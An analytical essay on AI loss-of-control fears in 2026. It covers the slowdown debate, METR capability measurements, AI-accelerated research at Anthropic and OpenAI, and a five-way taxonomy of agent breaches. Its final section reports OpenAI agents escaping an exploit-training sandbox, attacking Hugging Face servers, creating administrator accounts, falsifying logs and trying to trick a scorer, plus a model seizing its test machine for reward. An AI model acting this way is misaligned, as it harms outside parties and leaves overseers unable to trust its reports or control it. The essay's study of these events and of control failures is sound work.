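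None of the premises mentions consciousness, hatred of humans or a wish to be free.

### Who defends the argument

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave two reasons for slowing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and that its progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. This reason covers the first and third premises. The second reason was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. The attack did little damage, but he worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents with the same faults and more capability could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

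This forecast uses only half of the second premise, because Amodei assumes that agents will misbehave about as much as they do now and attributes the disaster to their greater capability alone. The forecast is his personal judgement, and the step from breaking into one company to holding the whole internet is very large.

Amodei treats the fourth premise as something people can change. He proposes outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, then limits agreed among companies in democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments. He uses "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make models safe while training continues. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to act as agents, and studying them for signs of danger would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. Now, he argues, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.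 But if safety researchers need fairly dangerous models to study, developers have to get close to the danger before they slow down, and recognise how close they are.

In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. The comparison extends Wiener's point about a slow operator to governments.

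Amodei had also signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that employees of AI companies published in late July. One copy carries 1,171 signatures, including those of the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and several of Anthropic's co-founders. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that the signatories came from nearly a dozen firms. The signatories saw "a real risk" that AI capability would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They expected no company to solve this alone because, they said, every company and country is under intense pressure not to be the one that slows down.

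The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, although news stories such as *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) described the statement as a call for a slowdown. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi argues that this distinction is why so many people could sign. A person can want these tools to exist without wanting to use them now, so the number of signatures shows that many insiders take the first and third premises seriously, but not that they think disaster is near. Some clearly do think so. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, added a comment comparing AI that builds better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

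Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He often asks for examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, and offers only a baby controlling its mother. He also argues that an agent pursuing almost any goal will find it useful to gain more control. I think the first argument is a weak analogy, since no species has ever designed and tested the more intelligent thing in advance. The second is better because it explains why an AI would seek control.

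Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, asked at a conference in India in November 2026, "How do we retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves?" "Forever" is a very demanding standard, because a safeguard with a 1% chance of failing each year has about an even chance of failing within 69 years. Hindustan Times also reported his explanation of the Hugging Face attack, which was that OpenAI asked its agents to do well on a hacking exam, and stealing information from another company was a way to do well. As in Wiener's bottle factory example, the machines pursued the goal they were given in a way their owners didn't intend, and this argument doesn't depend on an analogy with babies.

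A United Nations scientific panel of 40 experts from every region of the world supports parts of the argument in more careful terms. The UN (2026) released the panel's preliminary report on 1 July. According to UN News' *‘The science is here’*, the panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, growing evidence that they sometimes do not, and a lack of reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the panel, told reporters that the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because all 40 members had to agree on it.

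The members wrote the report in about a month and a half, using figures that run only to May, so it does not take the Hugging Face attack into account. The absence of a guarantee is weak evidence by itself, since no engineer can guarantee that an aircraft will never crash. The lack of reliable methods matters more because it bears directly on the third premise. The panel offers little help on the fourth premise. Its other co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said it makes no policy recommendations because they would politicise its evidence.

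### Who disputes it

Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, disputes the first premise. He argues that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, partly because they lack a good model of the physical world. He may be right, but an agent doesn't need human-level intelligence in everything to break into a computer. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador also argued that the drive to dominate evolved in social animals and does not come with intelligence. That is a good reply to anyone who expects machines to crave power, but a weaker one to Hinton's second argument, in which an agent seeks control only because it helps finish a job.

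Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor focus on the third premise in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published by AI as Normal Technology. They distinguish alignment, which means getting a model to act as its developers intend, from AI control, which means securing the system around the model in case it doesn't. They argue that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. They are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace with capability if companies and governments invest in it, and they want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do.

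They write that people will be able to control more capable agents only with enough investment in control. So they and Amodei agree on more than their reputations suggest, and they mainly disagree about whether better engineering and management can close the gap without a general slowdown. If known methods would have stopped the attack, though, it matters a great deal why OpenAI wasn't using them, because a safeguard that a company leaves switched off does not weaken the third premise.

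Narayanan also argues, in Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, that AI will take decades to transform the world because so many bottlenecks stand between greater capability and real effects. This is persuasive for jobs and economic growth, where firms have to reorganise their work around a new tool. It is less reassuring about agents that break out of a developer's own tests, because they can cause harm before any customer has adopted them.

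In a Breakthrough Journal essay, two writers dispute the second premise. They have spent much of their careers criticising predictions of environmental catastrophe, and they say they have no expertise in AI. They call the idea of misalignment incoherent because people apply the term both to a model that follows instructions to make a bioweapon and to one that ignores instructions and hacks a website to solve a problem. They add that people don't agree on a single set of human values that a model could match.

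This is a fair complaint about the word, but the four premises do not depend on that word. A developer can say in advance which servers an agent may not touch, and anybody can check afterwards whether it touched them.

The critics' other objection is about evidence. Every high-profile incident, they write, involved models in tests designed to push them to their limits, much as test pilots push a prototype aircraft. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had turned off safeguards that it uses in its commercial products. That is a good reason not to assume that an AI agent doing a company's accounts will behave the same way. But the incident also affected Hugging Face, a real company outside the experiment, so it was not just a successful test.

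The essay also gives an explanation that many of the people who warn would accept. The models were rewarded for undetected cheating during training, so they learned to cheat and hide it, and then did the same when given impossible tasks. The essay treats this as a reason to fix training and to worry more about human misuse. But if developers keep missing some of the cheating, the same process could produce more capable models that cheat.

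### Whether the fear serves the companies

Amodei called for a slowdown while his company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes the tension between such warnings and the companies' continued spending on more capable systems. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic was winning the race and telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market. Quartz read one of Amodei's earlier essays as partly a "positioning statement". A company that says its product might overpower humanity is also saying the product is extremely powerful, and an agreed slowdown could protect whichever company is ahead.

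Critics disagree about what the companies gain. Some suspect them of advertising, while others think they want relief from the enormous cost of the race. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, China's Global Times accused Amodei of trying to preserve American dominance. These motives could coexist, but a plan to excite investors with rapid growth is hard to reconcile with a plan to grow more slowly.

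There is also evidence that the worry is sincere. Wiener, for example, had no AI company to promote. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) describes "fear and dread bordering on panic" among researchers and executives at a largely off-the-record conference, where they had less to gain from performing for customers. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10% and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which would be an odd way to promote the company.

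Neither sincerity nor self-interest settles whether a claim is true. Motive matters most when outsiders have to take a company's word. Amodei's claim that AI is now speeding up its own development rests heavily on what companies see internally, so it deserves more suspicion than his account of Hugging Face, which independent researchers also investigated. Motive also matters in choosing a remedy. Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but he objects to letting the industry police itself.

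### Politicians on several sides

President Trump rejected the slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and dismissed the campaign for it as a conspiracy. His position concerns the fourth premise, since he does not want American developers to slow down, whatever the other three imply. Opinion on the issue does not divide neatly between left and right. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* describes how the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders ended up on the same side as the conservative commentator Tucker Carlson and the podcaster Joe Rogan. The writer Jasmine Sun explained there that anger about data centres had merged with worries about agents, and that much of the left had stopped seeing AI risk as a marketing trick.

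In Congress, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would create an emergency shutdown power. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi called the bill a real attempt but pointed out that it would permanently override state laws and that nobody else could enforce it if the responsible official did not want to. In Europe, Finland's president Alexander Stubb and Norway's prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre called for mandatory tests before release and a legal ban on systems that fail them.

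### Film images and the November outages

Stories about disobedient creations are much older than computers. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, traced the fear from the sorcerer's apprentice to Frankenstein. The apprentice's broom fetches water exactly as told and never stops, while Frankenstein's creature turns on its maker. Films such as *The Terminator* have mostly followed Frankenstein, but the argument requires only a machine that does harm by following its instructions, as the broom does. Because people confuse the two dangers, sceptics think they have answered the fear by showing that machines have no malice, and frightened people see a hostile mind behind ordinary faults.

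In November 2026 a member of the US cabinet helped spread a rumour of this kind. Microsoft's services failed on 12 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights nationwide on the 13th, and United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase had trouble on the 16th. That evening Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security secretary, said on Fox News that a cyberattack was very unlikely, but that someone in the technology industry had blamed "SI", or super intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) reported the theory that AI programs rewrote and repaired their own code and overwhelmed older, slower systems. Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026) noted that Mullin offered no technical evidence.

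Investigators found more ordinary causes. Microsoft traced its outage to a software defect, unnoticed in its gateway servers since July. A routine switchover added traffic while about 14% of capacity was already unavailable, and at the worst point more than 80% of the gateway servers stopped responding. At the FAA, after a contractor installed a new router, old telecommunications equipment became unstable under about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. The agency's head said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related", according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026). The Daily Beast's *New Theory Emerges After Flight Disaster Goon’s Outage Chaos* reported that the contractor later blamed two incompatible types of router.

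AI may still have contributed indirectly to some of the other failures. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the outages were separate and came from maintenance and technical changes. But The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026) cites two unnamed people who linked most of them to a rush to patch security flaws with AI. *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026) likewise cites specialists who say that AI models find flaws faster than companies can safely fix them. If these sources are right, the AI systems did what people asked, and people could not keep up with the results. That would modestly support the third premise but not the second.

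## Whether AI capability is accelerating

"AI is accelerating" can mean that AI systems are already very capable, that their capability is rising quickly, or that the rise is getting quicker. A car at a steady 200 km/h is going very fast but isn't accelerating. The argument behind the fear assumes only that capability is rising quickly, but people who expect disaster within a year or two usually also assume that the rise is getting quicker.

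There is strong evidence that AI capability is rising fast. Progress also sped up around 2024. It may have sped up again since late 2025, at least at Anthropic, but most of the evidence for that is not public.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays experienced professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and staff check its successes for reward hacking. Finally, METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length:

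chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, h is the 50% time horizon, meaning the value of t at which the agent's chance of success is one half, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the agent should complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, and the agent usually finishes several times faster. An agent with that horizon can't necessarily do whatever an employee does in two hours, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, and the people it times are new to the material, like a freelancer on the first day. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always completed about a third, never completed another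 third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Progress counts as accelerating here only if the horizon takes less and less time to double. Suppose a horizon of one hour doubles every four months. It reaches eight hours after one year and 64 after two. A graph in hours bends sharply upwards, because the horizon gains seven hours in the first year and 56 in the second, but the growth rate is constant at eightfold a year.

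### METR's series

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated. The horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. (METR corrected a statistical mistake in March that had affected its measurements.)

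| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Both sets of tasks show faster growth since 2024. But switching to the new tasks raised the latest growth rate from about tenfold a year to 17-fold for the same AI models, so the exact doubling time of 89 days is unreliable. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks expected to take a person eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. Its estimate for Opus 4.5 ranged from under three hours to over 12.

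METR's estimate of the doubling time is more trustworthy than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis treating the human times as uncertain. A consistent error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but no version of the analysis moved the doubling time by as much as 10%. Multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't change how long they take to double. The doubling time would change if, for example, METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler could not check whether it had.

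The statistician Fithian (2026) calculated in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This could exaggerate the speed-up, because the faster trend starts in the easy range, where GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of about six minutes. However, the horizon also grew more than fivefold in the nine months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, well past the easy range. It doubled about every 16 weeks, which is still much faster than every seven months. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, but the speed-up does not seem to come only from the easy tasks.

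*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no scale of AI capability has equal steps the way a thermometer does, so whether progress is accelerating depends on what we choose to measure. This is a good reason to distrust claims about "intelligence" doubling. It matters less for practical questions, such as how much work an agent can do before somebody checks it, where hours are a sensible unit.

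### The measurement ceiling

By the spring of 2026, METR had too few tasks that were hard enough for the strongest models. It estimates the task length at which a model fails half the time, so it needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. On 8 May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June it said its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. The chart therefore cannot show whether the doubling time shortened in 2026, the year that most of the current argument is about.

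METR had earlier compared its exponential curve with a hyperbolic one, in which growth keeps getting faster and the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date. The exponential fitted much better. But the comparison included no models released after March 2025, so it can't rule out a more recent change.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is METR's newest evaluation of public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that required judgement. METR staff asked the models to design new tests for AI systems and found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical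 arguments. These results confirm that progress is fast, at least on work that a computer can check, but exponential growth at a steady rate does not mean that progress is accelerating.

### Capability scores and hacking skill

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many AI tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its analysis *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. The newer rate was about 15 points a year, which implies a rate of roughly eight points a year before then.

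In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon at 80% success. By that rule, the horizon would have doubled every seven or eight months before April 2024 and every four months afterwards, which is close to what METR found. The rule comes from METR's data, so the match isn't independent proof.

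Since that jump, the index has risen steadily. A later Epoch estimate put the rise at 14 points a year since autumn 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The difference is small enough that the choice of models and dates could explain it.

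The speed-up may also be limited to some kinds of work. Epoch AI found it on three measures that are weighted heavily towards programming and mathematics. Companies have deliberately worked on both fields, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up on work that is harder to score.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that the faster pace would fade in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies could increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly only while it was a small part of their computing budgets. That is plausible, but the index showed no slowdown by September.

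For containment, hacking skill matters more than a general capability score. In May the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that 2026 results on its hacking tasks were above the trend since 2024. The fear depends less on speculation about general intelligence here than in most areas, because an agent that can find flaws in software can find them in its own test environment.

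### How AI could speed up its own development

The strongest reason to expect further acceleration is recursive self-improvement. A company gives its newest model to its own researchers, and agents write the code for experiments, start training runs and monitor them overnight. The researchers can then try more ideas each month and find more that work. They build those ideas into the next model, which arrives sooner or is more capable than it would otherwise have been. The researchers then repeat the process with better agents.

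This loop does not have to produce runaway growth. If agents double the speed of research and then get no better at it, progress continues at twice the old pace but stops accelerating. For progress to keep accelerating, each new model has to shorten the wait for the next. Suppose the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes four-fifths as long as the one before it. The waits are 12, 9.6 and 7.7 months, and so on, and they add up to less than 12/(1 − 0.8) = 60 months no matter how many generations there are. But if ideas become harder to find and each generation takes a quarter longer than the last, the waits are 12, 15 and nearly 19 months, and progress slows.

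The loop could fade because large training runs take weeks or months, experiments compete for a limited number of chips, and someone has to decide which results to trust. It would grow stronger if agents became good at choosing what to study, or if they could learn as much from smaller experiments.

### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that its engineers produced about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter as in 2024, Business Standard reported. The company said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind those percentages.

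Engineers can write eight times as much code without making eight times as much progress. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, wrote about what Anthropic's code figures might imply, and one commenter explained why. If engineers spent half their time on other work, and each piece of code still needed as much of that work, even instant coding could only double their output. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that the engineers cut back on the other work, or that they now produce a lot of code that wasn't worth writing before. Another commenter described testing many more product ideas without finding good ones any more often.

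OpenAI reports that its agents have become much better at research tasks but still fail at most of the longer ones. In September, *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that overall progress would probably be slower than its figures for agent use suggested. A November update with the same title estimated that, between March and October, the share of tasks agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

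Some of that rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to hand over. Success also varied with the kind of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Researchers still credited people with most of the central ideas behind OpenAI's latest models, although some who worked on pretraining said they had developed ideas together with Codex, the company's coding agent. One doubted that people's advantage in choosing ideas would last long.

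### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Outsiders rarely get to check such claims. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, with access to internal test scores, computing figures and about 15 interviews, and published the result on 5 November. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

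thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the conclusions at length. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate includes unreleased models, which may be why the public index shows nothing so dramatic.

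Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives less publicised figures from the same assessment. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier rate. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. A company that starts behind can improve unusually fast for a while even if the best AI in the world is not improving any faster.

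METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this very uncertain. It was confident that Anthropic had not simply begun increasing its training compute faster. But the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the speed-up. Both findings could be right, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. To separate these causes properly, Anthropic would need to be compared with a similar team working without AI, and no such team exists.

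Staff surveys don't solve this problem. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If they were right, something else must be holding the company back, because its models were improving only about twice as fast. More likely, people also overestimate how much AI helps them. In a May review, METR (2026) had already called an earlier Anthropic survey weak evidence, citing its small sample, its framing and people's difficulty in judging their own speed-up.

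Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described it as more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. For judging the speed of progress, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless, and the range from 1.3 to 3 matters far more. According to thezvi, the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document describing the model's tests and risks, gave an estimate of at least 1.5.

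The pace of future progress is even less certain. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. From this, thezvi concludes that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the well-known AI 2027 forecast, expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, but that most people who worry about such extreme risks still think they are a few years away.

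The redactions make these forecasts hard to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said the missing details could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable safety argument, though withholding the details also protects Anthropic's commercial secrets. Readers who can't see the evidence should probably treat the doubling as a serious expert estimate rather than an established fact.

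### Naam's case that real work is much harder

Naam thinks test scores badly exaggerate what agents can do. After adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, he calculates that agents at OpenAI have an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, meaning they complete 80% of real research tasks that would take a person that long. At Google the horizon is about nine minutes. Horizons estimated from test scores would be 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart predicted.

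His first point affects estimates of the level of capability but not its growth rate, because a large but constant gap between tests and real work would delay each milestone by a fixed time. His claim that the gap is widening is a more serious challenge to the view that capability is accelerating.

The answer depends heavily on the success rate used to measure the horizon. OpenAI's four percentages from March and October are enough to draw two rough METR-style curves. On those curves, the 50% horizon grows from about 50 minutes to two and a quarter hours, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon grows only from about 13 minutes to 16. The exact times are unreliable because the calculation ignores Naam's adjustments and extends the curves well below the two-hour tasks. But it shows how Naam and OpenAI can both be right, since agents have become much better at sometimes finishing long tasks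 but only slightly better at reliably finishing short ones.

Unreliability is good evidence that the AI research loop won't soon run without people, because somebody has to find and repair the failures. It is much less reassuring about whether AI will stay within its boundaries. If 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of getting out of a test environment, about ten will get out on average, and one escape may be enough to cause harm.

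### What growth means for a yearly safety review

Suppose a company designs its safeguards for agents that can do one-hour tasks, and reviews those safeguards once a year. If the length of the tasks agents can do doubles every seven months, they will be able to do tasks of about 3.3 hours by the next review. If it doubles every four months, they will be able to do eight-hour tasks. Neither case involves acceleration, because the doubling time is constant. With a four-month doubling time, the company would have to review its safeguards every four months so that task length no more than doubles between reviews.

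Longer tasks weaken some safeguards but not others. A file server that blocks an agent from the payroll folder will still block it in the eighth hour, unless the agent finds a flaw. But a supervisor who read every step of an hour's work may only skim a full day's, and a harmful plan can be spread over many steps that each look innocent. An eightfold rise in task length doesn't mean eight times the danger, because task length doesn't measure how often agents try to do something they shouldn't.

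## What counts as breaking a boundary, and what happened in 2026

In the second half of 2026, AI companies and outside testers disclosed dozens of cases in which agents accessed systems they should not have. The cases had different causes, although journalists often wrote that the AI had "gone rogue". A company that misidentifies the cause of a case will fix the wrong problem.

### Five kinds of breach

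At the furniture wholesaler with an AI agent in its accounts office, "the AI broke its limits" could mean any of these:

1. A person misuses the system. The disgruntled clerk gets the agent to send customers a letter containing the clerk's own account number.
2. The system makes an error. The agent reads "1.500" on a German invoice as one and a half euros and underpays the supplier.
3. The boundary was never properly in place. The administrator meant to lock the payroll folder but locked the one next to it, and the agent opens payroll while looking for an order number.
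4. The agent knowingly exceeds its permission to finish a task. It notes that the head of accounts must approve payments above €5,000, then splits a €9,000 invoice in two so that neither half reaches her.
5. The agent works to escape correction. The head of accounts decides to shut it down, and it copies itself to another machine or deletes the records she would need to find out what it did.

Short names for these are misuse, error, missing boundary, overreach and resistance. One event can involve several of them.

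"Knowingly" can mean that the agent's written reasoning mentions the limit before the agent crosses it. An investigator can check this without deciding whether the agent is conscious. The test is imperfect, because a model's written reasoning may leave out something that affected its behaviour.

Distinguishing these cases matters because they need different remedies. If a boundary was missing, locking the right folder fixes the problem. After overreach, a better lock may not be enough, because the next agent with a deadline may look for another way around it. Resistance is the most serious because it disables the logs and off switches that people need to deal with the other problems.

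Overreach and resistance can look alike in a log. The agent is overreaching if it falsifies a record so that an automatic check lets a payment through, but resisting if it falsifies the same record so that the head of accounts won't stop it.

### When people lose control

Loss of control depends on what people can still do, regardless of how the agent caused it. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the UN's scientific panel on AI says it occurs when humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term only for a worse situation, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible.

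Any of the five kinds of breach can happen without people losing control. If the wholesaler's agent knowingly splits the invoice, the head of accounts can still switch it off and ask the bank for the money back. People can also lose control without any overreach or resistance, for example when a simple error spreads through a system faster than anyone can shut it down.

Many people use "loss of control" much more loosely. Stuart Russell calls the events of 2026 "significant loss of control", and California's attorney general counts at least 80 losses of control at OpenAI. Some of these events may have met the UN panel's definition for a few hours or days. None of the cases made public in 2026 meets the stricter definition, because people regained control each time.

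### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in breaking into software. Some used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to customers, and others used an unusually persistent research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. It hadn't noticed that many of the exercises might be impossible to solve as instructed, and it later found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of them.

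From 8 July, agents escaped their isolation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. The three investigators, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. According to OpenAI, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

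Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. On 16 July it disclosed an attack "by an autonomous AI agent" without knowing whose agent it was, and said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An alarm about unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems started an investigation on 19 July, which linked that activity to the attack a day later. By then agents had also gained administrator access to parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, and staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

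OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop this. In May, agents in training began leaving each other notes asking for missing files, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using a message board, and advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI found that they had taken over an internal service. It made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. Axios concluded in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. Even when monitoring works, people can fail to correct an agent if nobody with authority understands what the monitoring has detected.

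The agents' own reasoning shows that this was overreach, since many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One noted that "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", but carried on after adding that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Of 533 agents active on the board around the height of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. The investigators describe one agent that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. They found between three and six that considered alerting a human, but none that tried.

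The agents observed some limits, but inconsistently. One asked the others whether it could email a researcher to request access to some data, and another vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). The agent that vetoed the email was apparently the one that had first found a way into Hugging Face's servers.

OpenAI says the agents were trying to find solutions to their exercises, but the outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, think most were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. These accounts overlap a good deal, since an AI-assisted analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' work. The agents expected the scorer to check their logs for cheating. It didn't, so they could have passed by handing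 in answers they had already obtained improperly.

There is much less evidence of resistance. Agents falsified entries in about 7% of the logs that the investigators examined, but the cases they found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer. Agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but rarely about hiding from people. When Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, some waited or told the others that a login no longer worked. Still, falsified logs also give false information to the people who read them.

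From 8 to 20 July, OpenAI failed to constrain these agents, which fits part of the UN panel's definition of loss of control. It could still stop them but, like the patient in Wiener's comparison, didn't know that it needed to. It began stopping them within hours once staff understood the problem, but the attack had already faded by then. Its main coordinators had all stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because some outside process shut them down, though apparently not in response to the attack.

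OpenAI also found that training had encouraged such behaviour. In one training exercise, the model had to set a particular time for a post on a test website, but the site had no option for this. The model took full control of its test machine, changed the time and received a reward. This kind of out-of-bounds probing became more frequent over part of one of the research model's training runs.

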